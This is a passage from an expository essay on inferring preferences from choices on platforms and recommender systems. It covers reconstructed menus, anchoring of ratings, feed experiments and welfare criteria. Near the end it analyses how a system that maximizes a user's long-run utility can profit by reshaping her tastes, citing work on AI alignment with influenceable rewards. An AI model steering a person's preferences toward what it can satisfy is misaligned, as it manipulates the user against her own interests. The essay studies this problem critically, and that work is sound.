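People might click on the top hotels because reaching them takes less effort, or because they assume the site lists the best ones first. To separate these explanations, Ursu used ads for unnamed, discounted hotels that Expedia sometimes inserted into its results. Each ad pushed the hotels below it down the page for reasons unrelated to their quality. People clicked less often on the hotels that had moved down, so effort matters. Ursu concludes that rankings work through effort and not expectations, but the test shows that effort plays a part more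 clearly than it rules out expectations.

Ursu estimates the average effect of position at $2.64. Earlier studies of online hotel choice, which lacked random rankings, gave estimates as high as $35. An analyst using data without random rankings could mistake the effects of a hotel's price or quality for effects of position, and so badly misjudge how much people care about price or quality.

### Menus reconstructed from page views

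Many datasets don't record what the site displayed, so analysts have to guess the menus. PrefGraph's *Recommender Systems*, a documentation page for software that runs revealed preference tests, shows how to do this with RetailRocket, an online retail dataset of about 2.76 million events, such as product page views and purchases. A gap of 30 minutes ends a session. The products a user viewed during a session become the menu, and the one she bought becomes her choice.

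About 45,000 sessions have exactly one purchase and at least two products on the menu. The median menu has three products, and only about 1,200 users have five or more such sessions. The dataset has 417,053 products, so a user's menus may hardly overlap. If no product appears in two of her sessions, her choices satisfy SARP whatever she buys.

This reconstruction avoids treating the whole catalogue as the menu, but it leaves out every product the customer saw in a list and rejected without opening its page. It can also include products that were not really options. Suppose a customer looks at a kettle and a toaster and buys the kettle. A month later she opens the kettle's page again to check how to clean it, then buys the toaster. The reconstructed menu contains both products each time, so her two purchases seem to contradict each other.

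The package can also test whether limited attention could explain such contradictions. The documentation overstates the result when it says that a user who fails SARP but passes this test has consistent preferences and simply didn't notice some items. The theory of attention filters is hard to refute, so passing may mean very little. Inattention is also a strange explanation here, because the menus contain only products whose pages the user opened.

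### Prices and qualities that people misjudge

Even a perfect record of what people saw doesn't show what they thought they were getting. Sam, for example, saw the wasabi he ate but thought it was avocado cream.

Shoppers can make a similar mistake about prices. In 2009 the economists Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft published an experiment they had run in an American grocery store, where price tags normally leave out sales tax. When they added tags showing the price with tax, demand for those products fell by about 8 percent, although customers paid the same as before. They also found that people's alcohol consumption responded more to taxes included in the posted price than to taxes added at the register.

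An analyst who infers preferences from prices can be misled when shoppers overlook a tax. Suppose a chocolate bar and a packet of biscuits both have a price tag of 2.00, but tax adds 0.20 to the chocolate at the till. A shopper who forgets the tax takes the chocolate because she likes it slightly better. An analyst who uses the amounts at the till will conclude that the chocolate is worth at least 0.20 more to her than the biscuits. That conclusion may be wrong, because she might have bought the biscuits if she had remembered the tax.

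Quality is harder to correct for than tax, because people often can't judge a film or a holiday until they have tried it. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, model a person who chooses among such items according to her beliefs. The value she gives an item in advance is

μ − ½γΣ

where μ is how much she expects to enjoy it (measured in money), Σ is the variance of her belief, which is larger when she is less sure, and γ is her aversion to risk.

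Suppose the items are films. At first she expects a value of 0 from each, with a variance of 1. She watches one and finds it worth 0.5. In a numerical example from the paper, she now expects 0.25 from a similar film, with a variance of 0.75, and 0.125 from a less similar one, with a variance of about 0.94. The similar film looks better and safer, so she picks it.

If the first film had been worth −0.5, she would expect −0.25 from the similar film and −0.125 from the other. The model assumes that she always watches something, so with γ at 1, she would switch to the less similar film. With γ at 2, the similar film has a value of −1 and the other about −1.06, so she would watch another film like the one she disliked because she is less uncertain about it. An analyst who assumed that she chooses films she enjoys would conclude that she likes that kind of film.

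### Asking people what they expect

Researchers can separate beliefs from tastes by asking about beliefs directly. In *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) did this on MovieLens, a website where people rate films and get recommendations. From March 2023 to May 2024, the site showed users films and asked whether they had seen them. For films they hadn't seen, users could enter the rating they expected to give, from 0.5 to 5, and how sure they were, from 1 to 5.

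People were more likely to watch films they expected to like and films they were sure about. A viewer may therefore skip a film either because she is confident she would dislike it or because she has no idea what it is like. We can't tell these cases apart from a log of what she watched, but we can from her answers about what she expected and how sure she was. Her answers also allow a fairer test of her choices, because it would be unfair to blame her for skipping a film she would have loved if she had good reason to expect to hate it.

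The main weakness of the data is that few people answered. The site asked users about films about three million times and received 28,457 answers, a response rate below 1 percent. Only 3,199 users ever answered, and 19,182 never did. Users were no more likely to answer about popular films than obscure ones, but those who answered may be unusually devoted to films or to the site. The data are also of little use for studying how recommendations change beliefs, because only 9.5 percent of the average user's answers concerned films the site ever recommended to them.

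### Rewarding people for finding out

People may be poorly informed because getting better information takes effort. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) examines how a researcher could learn what people would want if they knew more.

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure is a standard way to measure what a product is worth to someone. She states the most she would pay, the researcher draws a price at random, and she buys at that price if it is no higher than her stated maximum. She has no reason to misstate her maximum, but she may have little reason to study the product first.

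Suppose a new pair of headphones is worth 60 to everyone if the battery lasts and 20 if it doesn't. People who think the two cases are equally likely will state a value of 40. If the battery lasts, their answers are all 20 too low, and asking more people won't bring the average closer to 60.

Camara and colleagues add a bet before the procedure, in which each participant predicts the average amount that participants will state and receives a large bonus for accuracy. If some participants find out about the battery, the average will depend on what they learn, so the others need to find out too in order to predict it well. When this works, people keep learning until their remaining errors are unrelated to each other and so cancel out in a large group.

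However, if all the participants expect the others to stay ignorant, they can all correctly predict an average of 40 without learning anything. The researcher then gets the same estimate as someone who knew only what the participants believed at the start. Camara and colleagues prove that their method never does worse than this, and that no method can offer the same guarantee for some other quantities, such as how many people would buy at a given price.

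These results assume that the researcher can spend unlimited money and that everyone can discover what the product is worth to them at some finite cost. Even then, the method estimates the average value in a population, so it wouldn't show which participants would regret buying the headphones.

### Labels that change how options look

Shops also influence beliefs on purpose, for example by labeling a product a bestseller. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) assumes that a product x has utility u(x) without a label and u(x) + v(x) with one, where v(x) is never negative. An analyst can test this by changing the labels but not the products.

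According to the model, removing the label from a product a person didn't choose should not affect her choice. Suppose she chooses x when only y has a label, and z when no product does. The first choice implies that u(x) is greater than u(z), and the second implies the opposite, so no values of u and v fit both.

The model also restricts how a whole population can choose. In an example from the paper, 70 percent of people choose A when nothing has a label, 45 percent when either B or C has one, and 10 percent when both do. The model can't produce this pattern, even though it looks like what we would expect if labels attract people. Labeling B alone draws 25 percent of people away from A, and so does labeling C alone. Anyone who sticks with A in both cases must prefer it to the labeled B and the labeled C, so they will also choose A when both have labels. The two labels together can therefore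 draw away at most 50 percent of people, so at least 20 percent must still choose A.

If choices pass the test, the analyst can learn how much difference a label makes, but not whether u or u + v is the better guide to welfare. A person could make exactly the same choices whether the label truthfully reports that most buyers were pleased with the product or the seller paid for it. In the first case the label leaves her better informed, while in the second she was probably better off judging without it.

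### Menus selected to suit the person

All the corrections so far concern how people see their menus. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, assumes that people see and correctly judge everything on the menu, and shows that an analyst can still be badly wrong about their preferences.

In Wang's main example, a food delivery platform serves a city where half the people like sushi best and half like pizza best. It has two restaurants, Aki for sushi and Bella Napoli for pizza. Then an expensive sushi restaurant called Chiyo joins, but nobody ever orders from it. The platform guesses that sushi lovers are the most likely to try Chiyo, so it shows all three restaurants to 90 percent of sushi lovers and 10 percent of pizza lovers. Everyone else sees only the original two. The orders, as shares of all users, are as follows.

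| Menu | Aki | Bella Napoli | Chiyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aki and Bella Napoli | 5% | 45% | not offered |
| All three | 45% | 5% | 0% |

A platform gives half its users a menu of two restaurants, including Aki, and the other half a menu that adds a third, Chiyo. In the first group, 10 percent order from Aki, compared with 90 percent in the second. Chiyo doesn't affect anyone's choice. If the platform gave everyone the same menu, half would order from Aki, whether or not the menu included Chiyo. But an analyst might conclude from the difference between the groups that Chiyo is a decoy, an unattractive option that makes a similar one look good.

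Wang proves that this problem is completely general, since any pattern of choices across menus could come from a population of people who each choose their favorite option from the menu they get. For each combination of menu and choice in the data, Wang imagines a group of people who like the chosen option best of all. Each group's share of the population equals its combination's share of the data, and each group gets only the menu from its combination. When everyone picks their favorite, the choices match the data exactly.

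The usual tests of random utility models therefore also test whether the menus were independent of people's tastes. If a laboratory assigns menus at random and removing one option makes another less popular, no random utility model fits. In a platform's records, the same pattern could arise because the menus the platform chose were related to people's tastes.

The theorem applies to populations in which people have different rankings. If a person has a fixed ranking without ties and always picks her favorite, her choices satisfy SARP no matter who selects her menus. PrefGraph's documentation warns that a user's violations may come from "the recommender showing different assortments over time". This can be true only if her tastes also vary or the recorded menus are wrong. Suppose she wants sushi on some evenings and pizza on others, and the platform can tell which from her searches. Her record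 could then show the same false decoy effect as the city's. If her tastes don't vary, selected menus only limit what an analyst can learn. For example, a service that never offers her documentaries will have no evidence of how she ranks them.

### What menu frequencies can show

The choices in Wang's example still contain information about what people want, even though they can't be used to test whether people are rational. Wang uses the frequency of each menu to bound the share of the whole population that would choose an option from a given menu.

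- For the lower bound, we add up everyone who chose the option from a menu that contained all the options on the given menu.
- For the upper bound, we start from 100 percent and subtract everyone who chose one of the other options on the given menu when this option was also available.

On the menu of two, the lower bound on Aki's share is 5 + 45 = 50 percent, because all these people chose Aki when they could have had Bella Napoli. The other 50 percent did the opposite, so the upper bound, and therefore the share itself, is also 50 percent.

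Aki's share on the menu of three is between 45 and 50 percent. The lower bound is the 45 percent who chose Aki from that menu. The upper bound adds the 5 percent who chose Aki from the menu of two and might have preferred Chiyo if they had seen it. The data can't narrow this range without further assumptions, but it rules out the decoy effect, because Aki's share is already 50 percent without Chiyo and adding Chiyo can't raise it.

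The bounds can be much wider. Half of all users never had the chance to order from Chiyo, so the share of the population that would choose it from the menu of three could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

This calculation requires menu frequencies. Suppose only 10 percent of users got the menu of three, but the percentages within each menu stayed at 10 and 90. Aki's share on the menu of two would then be 0.18, and its share on the menu of three would be between 0.09 and 0.18. Wang notes that most datasets already record how often each menu appears, but that analysts usually discard this information.

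The same figures can show that the platform steered people. Between 90 and 100 percent of the users who would choose Aki from the menu of three got that menu, compared with 50 percent of all users.

### Comparing several markets

Wang adds two assumptions to find exact shares. The platform must use the same rule for assigning menus in every market, and a person's chance of getting a menu must depend only on what they would choose from it. The number of people who get a menu and choose a given option is then the number who would choose that option from the menu, multiplied by their chance of getting the menu. Tastes vary between markets but these chances don't, so an analyst can separate the two.

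Suppose the platform also operates in a second city, where 6 percent of all users get the menu of two and choose Aki, and 36 percent get it and choose Bella Napoli. Let a be the chance that someone who would choose Aki from this menu gets it, and b the same chance for someone who would choose Bella Napoli. The true shares of the two restaurants must add up to 1 in each city:

- First city: 0.05/a + 0.45/b = 1
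- Second city: 0.06/a + 0.36/b = 1

The only solution is a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Aki's true share is therefore 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 in the first city and 0.06/0.1 = 0.6 in the second.

This requires at least as many markets as there are options on the menu, and consumers' tastes must differ enough across markets for the equations to be independent. Two cities are enough for the menu of two but not for the menu of three. For a list of 200 hotels, the analyst would need at least 200 markets.

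The assumptions may also be false. A platform might show expensive restaurants to people with expensive phones, even if they would order the same pizza as everyone else. It might also try out different rules in different cities. Unlike the general model, this one can fail a test, for example if its equations imply a probability greater than 1. As with GARP, though, a failure wouldn't show which assumption was false.

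If the platform selects menus using only a person's order history and chance, an analyst with those histories can compare people whose histories match. Wang cites a 2021 paper by Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson that uses recorded characteristics of the choosers in a related way. A platform could also send randomly selected menus to a small share of its users, which would remove the problem for that group without any assumptions about how the platform usually selects menus.

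Wang's bounds also depend on which restaurants customers saw. The lower bound for Aki on the menu of three is based on treating every order from that menu as a decision against Chiyo. If Chiyo was at the bottom of the list and nobody scrolled that far, customers chose only between Aki and Bella Napoli. Aki's share among people who saw all three restaurants could then be anything from 0 to 0.5.

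## When the environment shapes preferences

Wang's delivery platform gave different menus to people whose tastes already differed. A menu can also change a person's tastes. A utility function may then fit her choices perfectly, even though other menus would have led her to rank the options differently.

### Four ways a ranking can change

Suppose a woman who used to watch the news every evening now watches short comedy clips. At least four processes could explain the switch:

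- She had never tried the clips, and when she did, she discovered that they suited tastes she already had.
- Watching clips became a habit, and each one made her enjoy the next one more.
- Her news service introduced a fee she couldn't afford, and she adapted by deciding that the news wasn't worth watching.
- She had no settled view of either, and constructed one on the spot from a cue such as a "most watched" label.

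The philosopher Jon Elster analyzed the third process in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In Elster's account, people adapt their wants without intending to, unlike someone who deliberately trains herself to want only what she can have. Adaptation also differs from discovery because it tends to reverse when the missing option returns. Elster raised it as an objection to utilitarianism, since if only satisfied wants count, the fox loses nothing.

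Choices are a poor guide to whether preferences have adapted to what is available. Suppose the fox prefers grapes to blackberries whenever he can reach both, but thinks the grapes sour whenever he can't reach them. He takes grapes from a menu of grapes and blackberries, and blackberries from a menu of blackberries and nuts. These choices are consistent, because he thinks the grapes sour only when he has no chance to refuse them. A test could find a contradiction only if he still thought them sour when they were back within reach, and refused them.

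### Orderly choices from an arbitrary start

The best-known evidence that preferences are constructed comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). The researchers showed 55 business students six products, such as wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

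Students with numbers in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. Yet over 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine more than the lower-rated one. An analyst would have found sensible rankings within each category, even though the dollar values were largely arbitrary.

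To rule out the possibility that the students didn't know enough about the products, the researchers played 132 other students an unpleasant 30-second sound. They asked one group whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, asked a second group the same about 50 cents, and asked a third group no such question. The students then stated, nine times, the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. On average, the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents, the 50-cent group for 60 cents, and the third group for 44 cents. Students also asked for more when the sound was longer, as they would if they had a stable dislike of it. The gap between the groups didn't shrink with experience.

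Competition didn't remove the effect of the starting amount either. When 53 students bid in small groups to be paid for listening to the sounds, the average payment per sound was 59 cents in groups first asked about $1 and 8 cents in groups first asked about 10 cents. Bids within each group converged, but to that group's own arbitrary level.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. If she happens to accept a price of $25, she will remember this and value a better bottle at more than $25. If she remembered all her choices and accepted transitivity, she would never violate it, so her consistency could come from memory instead of a ranking she had all along.

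The anchors seem to have affected how people converted discomfort into money, but not how unpleasant they found the sounds. In a further experiment with 90 students, those with social security numbers above the median asked for an average of $5.76 to hear the sounds, and the others asked for $3.55. But the number had no detectable effect on how they ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List found much weaker anchoring when they repeated one of the sound experiments for a paper published in 2014.

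### Changes that a consistency test can and cannot detect

Suppose a woman values a news report at 5 and a comedy clip at 4, and each clip she watches in full makes clips worth 0.5 more to her. She joins a video service that starts by playing three clips in full. Clips are now worth 5.5 to her, so she chooses a clip over a news report whenever the service offers both. If the log begins with her first choice, her recorded choices pass every consistency test.

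If the service had started with three news reports, clips would still be worth 4. She would choose the news every time and again pass every test. We could correctly infer her ranking at the time from either log, but the two rankings are opposites, and neither log contains evidence that her ranking could have been different.

A test can detect a change in preferences if it happens while the analyst is recording choices. Suppose a viewer chooses the news on ten evenings, the service then plays her three clips, and she chooses clips on the next ten evenings. These choices violate SARP, and the largest consistent set contains only half of them. Their order helps to distinguish a change of taste from noise. If the ten news choices and ten clip choices were in random order, the probability that all the news choices came first would be 1 in 184,756.

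Some changes within the data also go undetected. If clips rose from 5.5 to 9, she would keep choosing them. And if she chose between news and documentaries before the change, and between clips and football after it, none of her choices could conflict.

To detect a change in preferences that finished before the log began, the analyst needs evidence from outside the log. The analyst could, for example, compare people who received different feeds by chance.

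### Ratings that follow the recommendation

Many recommender systems show people a predicted rating before asking for their own. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) tested whether the prediction affects the rating people give. In their first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a sitcom they hadn't seen and rated it from 1 to 5. Most of them saw a "prediction" that the researchers had set at either 1.5 or 4.5.

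| When people saw the prediction | Average rating after a prediction of 1.5 | Average rating after a prediction of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system described as in early testing | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22 on average. The prediction had about the same effect whether people saw it before or after watching. A prediction shown afterward couldn't have changed how much they enjoyed the episode, so it probably affected how they judged or reported the experience. The difference was not statistically significant when the researchers described the system as unfinished, which suggests that people were not just moving their ratings toward any number they saw.

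In a second experiment, 149 of the 197 participants received predictions from a real recommender. The researchers raised these predictions by 1.5 points, lowered them by 1.5 points or left them unchanged. Ratings were 0.52 points higher with the raised predictions than with the lowered ones. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved roughly in proportion to how much the predictions had been distorted.

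The abstract of the later journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, describes the displayed rating as an anchor for the viewer's "constructed preference". But the same results could arise if people's preferences stayed the same and only how they used the rating scale changed. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that graphical displays caused less bias than numbers, though none removed it. They also found that part of the bias arises because the prediction and the person's answer use compatible scales, which suggests that this part reflects a change in how people report their preferences. But recommendations also influence how much people are willing to pay, according to ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, the abstract of a talk on this research.

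Even if only the reports change, they can mislead an analyst. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* describes how they contaminate the data that recommenders learn from. In the first two experiments, ratings moved by about a fifth of the difference between the predictions. Suppose a system predicts 4.5 for a film that a viewer would otherwise rate 3. If her rating moves a fifth of the way toward the prediction, she will give the film 3.3. The system's error then looks like 1.2 instead of 1.5, and the system treats the 3.3 as new evidence of her taste.

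### Feeds reassigned at random

Random assignment can show that a feed changes what people do, but people can behave differently without any change in preference. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment that replaced some users' personalized feeds with randomly drawn posts. The feed changed most for people with extreme preferences about toxic content. Suppose one of them used to see 60 toxic posts in every 100 and now sees 20. If she clicks on half of them each time, her clicks fall from 30 to 10, though she likes toxic posts as much as before.

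To isolate a change in preference, a researcher could assign feeds at random, then offer everyone the same options and compare their choices. Surveys come close to this because everyone answers the same questions, but an answer has no consequences for the respondent and may not match what they would choose.

In a 2023 experiment that included a survey, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X (formerly Twitter) to either a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. According to their paper, as quoted in the blog post *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, people who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching in the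 other direction had no comparable effect. According to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization (hostility between supporters of different parties).

The asymmetry resembles the news and clips example, in which the feed had finished changing her ranking before anyone started recording. It could also explain some earlier null results. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports that previous experiments, including a collaboration with Meta, found little effect from turning the algorithm off, but could not determine whether it had already shaped people's views.

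There are other explanations for the asymmetry. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after switching it off. Those accounts would still appear in a chronological feed, so the effect may last partly because the menu of posts has permanently changed. The two halves of the experiment also involved different people, and those who had been using the chronological feed may have been easier to influence than those who had been using the algorithm.

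Other experiments have had mixed results. In two experiments on Facebook and Instagram published in 2023, one showed people fewer like-minded sources and the other showed them fewer reshared posts. Neither reduced polarized attitudes, according to the review *Opinion dynamics*. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 9,386 social media users to one of five new ranking methods or a control group, and found statistically significant effects on polarization, positive experiences and time spent on the platform.

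*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) warns that effects on attitudes in earlier experiments were generally small and ambiguous, and that one user's result can depend on what others see. For example, friends may share posts that the algorithm showed them with a person who has a chronological feed. Comparing people with chronological feeds to people with algorithmic feeds would then understate the algorithm's influence.

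On this evidence, a feed can change some political opinions within weeks, but it doesn't always. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X study's researchers works, suggests in its summary that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities. The results provide little evidence about whether a feed can reverse someone's taste in films or food.

### Discovering tastes through a designed feed

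A feed can influence a person's choices for years without changing her tastes, if it controls what she learns about them. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer whose tastes are fixed but unknown to her. After each experience, she compares how much she enjoyed it with how much she expected to, and revises her estimates of her tastes. The provider decides which items she gets together.

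Suppose a news report is worth 5 to her and a clip 4, but she believes the reverse. The service gives her one of each. She expects a total of 9 and on average gets 9, so she has no reason to revise her beliefs. She could watch this bundle for years and still believe that she likes clips better. If she got a clip on its own, it would be worth 1 less than she expected, and she would start to correct her belief.

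In the model, her new estimates are the old ones plus ω × surprise, where

ω = Wx / (1 + x′Wx)

The vector x lists how much of each item she has just had. W is the inverse of a matrix that records how much of each item she has had so far and how often she has had them together. Suppose she has had each item once alone and both together once. If she now watches a clip alone and it is 1 better than expected, she raises her estimate for clips by 0.4 and lowers her estimate for news by 0.2, because she now credits clips with more of her enjoyment from the time she had both.

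A bundle can even make a mistake worse. Suppose she has the same history and mistaken beliefs, but the service gives her three news reports and two clips. She expects 22 and gets 23. Since she can't tell which items were better than expected, she raises her estimate for news by 0.24 and for clips by 0.06, although she already overvalued the clips.

A consumer learning her own tastes would learn fastest if she had one item at a time and every item equally often. Even without knowing her tastes, a provider can slow her learning by recommending items she has often had together, or speed it up by recommending combinations that break the usual pattern. Della Lena and colleagues show that a provider who profits from products she overestimates may prefer to keep her misinformed.

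The exact numbers are only illustrative, since real people don't remember and weigh every experience like a statistician, but the problem for revealed preference doesn't depend on those numbers. Once she stops learning, her choices will be consistent with her mistaken estimates. Observing the same choices on more evenings would only make an analyst more confident that she prefers clips.

### Clicking to steer the feed

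People can also try to shape their own feeds. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Some deliberately clicked on posts to get more like them or quickly skipped posts they disliked. The paper opens with a student, Ariela, whose feed has become repetitive, so she skips videos of a kind she normally enjoys. The researchers call this intentional implicit feedback, because people use ordinary clicks and skips to send the system a message.

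When a viewer expects her clicks to affect later recommendations, a click reveals a preference between possible future feeds as well as between videos. Suppose she values a clip at 5.5 and a news report at 5, but believes that choosing the news tonight will make each of the next ten evenings better by 0.1. Choosing the news gives her 0.5 less tonight but 1 more over the following ten evenings, so she chooses it. An analyst who treats the videos as the only options will wrongly conclude that she values the news report more than the clip.

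The analyst could include the future feed in the description of each option, as in inverse reinforcement learning. But he would need to know what she believes about the algorithm, and Li and colleagues note that users often rely on "folk theories" that may be wrong. If she skips a funny video because she wrongly thinks that a single view will fill her feed with comedy, the skip reflects her belief about the algorithm more than her taste in videos.

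Economists have begun to model this behavior. Li and colleagues describe work by Haupt and coauthors in which users choose strategically during an early phase because they know the system will use those choices to select later recommendations. Interviews with 34 active users can't show how common the behavior is, but they are reason enough not to assume that a click was only a choice of what to watch.

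### Explaining change with stable tastes

Some economists would deny that the woman's tastes changed when she moved from news to clips. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should explain behavior by differences in prices, incomes and past experience before resorting to differences in taste. In one of their examples, a person wants musical appreciation, which she produces from time spent listening and skill built up by past listening. Her desire for appreciation never changes, but as her skill grows, each hour of listening produces more appreciation, so she may listen more.

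The same reasoning applies to the news and the clips. Suppose she has always wanted entertainment. A news report provides 5 units of it, and a clip provides 4 + 0.5k, where k is the number of clips she has already watched. This formula explains why one feed led her to choose clips and the other led her to choose the news, since the feeds gave her different experience but didn't change her tastes.

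Like skill, beliefs can change what people choose without changing their preferences. Aridor and colleagues argue that people's preferences may be stable while each film they watch changes what they expect from similar ones. In their simulations, people watch an increasingly narrow range of films even without recommendations. An analyst might blame a platform for narrowing viewers' tastes when the viewers were only avoiding films they were unsure about. In the simulations, recommendations make each person's viewing more varied but also more similar to other people's.

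This reply makes the theory harder to test. If an analyst can assume whatever skill or belief he likes for each evening, stable tastes can explain any record of choices. To make the theory testable, he has to measure the experience and specify its effect. Suppose k is the number of clips she has watched, and only k matters. Because k never falls, she should never go back to choosing the news after she has begun to choose clips. If she went back, this version of the theory would be wrong.

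Revealed preference models of habit let utility depend on a limited part of the past. In 2010 the economist Ian Crawford derived a test of such a model for purchases, similar to Afriat's inequalities. When a smoker buys cigarettes, he pays for the pleasure of smoking now and for the effect, which may be negative, on how much he will enjoy smoking later. The analyst observes only the total price, so the test is whether any division of it between the two makes the purchases consistent.

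For choices from menus, a simple version lets her ranking depend on the last thing she watched. The analyst groups her choices by what she watched just before and tests each group separately. The log that switched from news to clips after ten evenings now passes, because she always chose the news after watching news and clips after watching a clip. The model would still fail if she chose the news after a clip on Monday but another clip after a clip on Tuesday.

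Each extension makes the test weaker. With 20 possible videos, the analyst may have to divide the choices into 20 groups, and most will be too small to contain a contradiction. If utility can depend on everything the viewer has ever watched, no two evenings are comparable, so her choices can't fail the test.

### Whose ranking the system should maximize

A system that maximizes a user's inferred utility over a long period can do better by changing her preferences than by satisfying her current ones. Suppose a service chooses one item for the woman in the example to watch each evening for ten evenings. News is always worth 5 to her, while clips start at 4 and gain 0.5 each time she watches one.

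| Values used to judge the feeds | Ten evenings of news | Ten evenings of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Her values at the start | 50 | 40 |
| Her values on each evening | 50 | 62.5 |
| Her values after ten clips | 50 | 90 |

A system that maximizes the total of her values across all the evenings will play clips, even if nobody designed it to change her, because the higher later values more than make up for the first few evenings. With fewer than five evenings, news gives the higher total, and at five the two are equal. A system that considered only the current evening would always play the news, so it would have no reason to cultivate a taste for clips, but also no reason to introduce her to anything else that takes time to enjoy.

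To calculate these totals, we have to assume that we can add her values across evenings and compare them between her earlier and later selves. Her choices reveal only which of the two options she ranked higher each evening, so they can't justify the totals. In practice, a service might add up clicks or viewing time. These are easy to measure but may rise for reasons unrelated to how much she values what she watches.

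Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to decide which values to use. A viewer who prefers news to clips will come to prefer clips if the service plays ten of them, but will still prefer news if it plays ten news reports. Either way, she will think the feed she got was the better one, so asking her afterwards whether she is satisfied can't settle which feed the service should have chosen.

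In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI system should do for a person whose preferences it can influence. Each definition either allowed influence the person might not want or made the system too cautious. Using only the person's initial values, for instance, would protect her from a feed that cultivates a taste for clips, but it would also rule out piano lessons for a child who doesn't yet care for music.

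Whether to use her later values depends partly on how she came to hold them. If she would always have liked clips and only needed to try them, her later choices are better informed. If she turned to clips because she could no longer afford the news, Elster's argument gives us a reason to discount her new preference, and she might want the news back if it became free. Her log would contain the same clips, chosen every evening, in both cases.

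## Checking whether the inferred utility is what the person wants

Suppose a viewer has settled tastes, sees every option and knows what each one is like. At eleven every night she can go to bed or play another comedy clip, and she plays the clip. The utility function that fits her choices ranks the clip above bed. But every morning she tells her sister that she wishes she had gone to bed. Correcting for noise, inattention or poor information won't remove this conflict, because her choices are already consistent, attentive and well informed. To find out whether the fitted utility function matches what she wants, an analyst has to compare it with something other than those choices.

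### Choosing against one's own interest

In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen argued that people sometimes choose out of commitment, even when they expect to be worse off for it. He distinguished this from sympathy, where a person's own welfare depends on what happens to others. Someone who donates to a campaign against torture because hearing about it makes her feel sick acts from sympathy. She acts from commitment if hearing about it doesn't make her feel any worse, but she donates because she thinks torture is wrong.

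Suppose two women each give 900 euros to a campaign instead of going on holiday. The first would have been too upset to enjoy the holiday, while the second would have enjoyed it very much. A utility function that ranks the donation above the holiday fits both choices, but it is only right about the first woman's welfare. We couldn't tell which woman is which by watching them make more choices between donations and holidays.

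An economist could reply that the second woman must have been better off donating, or she wouldn't have done it. That reply makes the link between choice and welfare true by definition. It also implies that a man who gives up his life for strangers is better off for it, so "welfare" no longer means how well a person's life goes for them.

Commitment can mislead a recommender too. A viewer might sit through a long report on a famine because he thinks he ought to know about it. A recommender that infers he enjoys such reports may send him one every evening.

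Sen also objected to defining welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. As Tech Policy Press' *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech Platforms* explains, he preferred to look at a person's capabilities, meaning what she is able to do or be, and her behavior shows only some of these. Two women can have identical viewing logs even if one stays in every evening because she likes to and the other because her street is dangerous.

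### Trusting choices only where they agree

Bernheim and Rangel designed their 2009 criterion for people whose choices conflict. They describe each choice by its menu of options and its ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't matter to someone judging the options. Examples are the order of a list and whether the person decides now or in advance. The analyst decides which conditions to admit as a fair test, and the criterion ranks two options only if the person's choices agree under all the admitted conditions.

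Suppose the viewer makes some choices at noon, which bind her that night, and others at eleven.

| When she chooses | Menu | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | Bed or a clip | Bed |
| Eleven | Bed or a clip | Clip |
| Noon | A clip or the shopping channel | Clip |
| Eleven | A clip or the shopping channel | Clip |

The criterion ranks the clip above the shopping channel, but it doesn't rank the clip against bed. Adding more conditions can't produce that ranking, because each one only gives her another chance to contradict an earlier choice. The analyst has to exclude some choices instead. If the choices at eleven are excluded, the criterion ranks bed above the clip, and excluding the choices at noon instead gives the opposite ranking.

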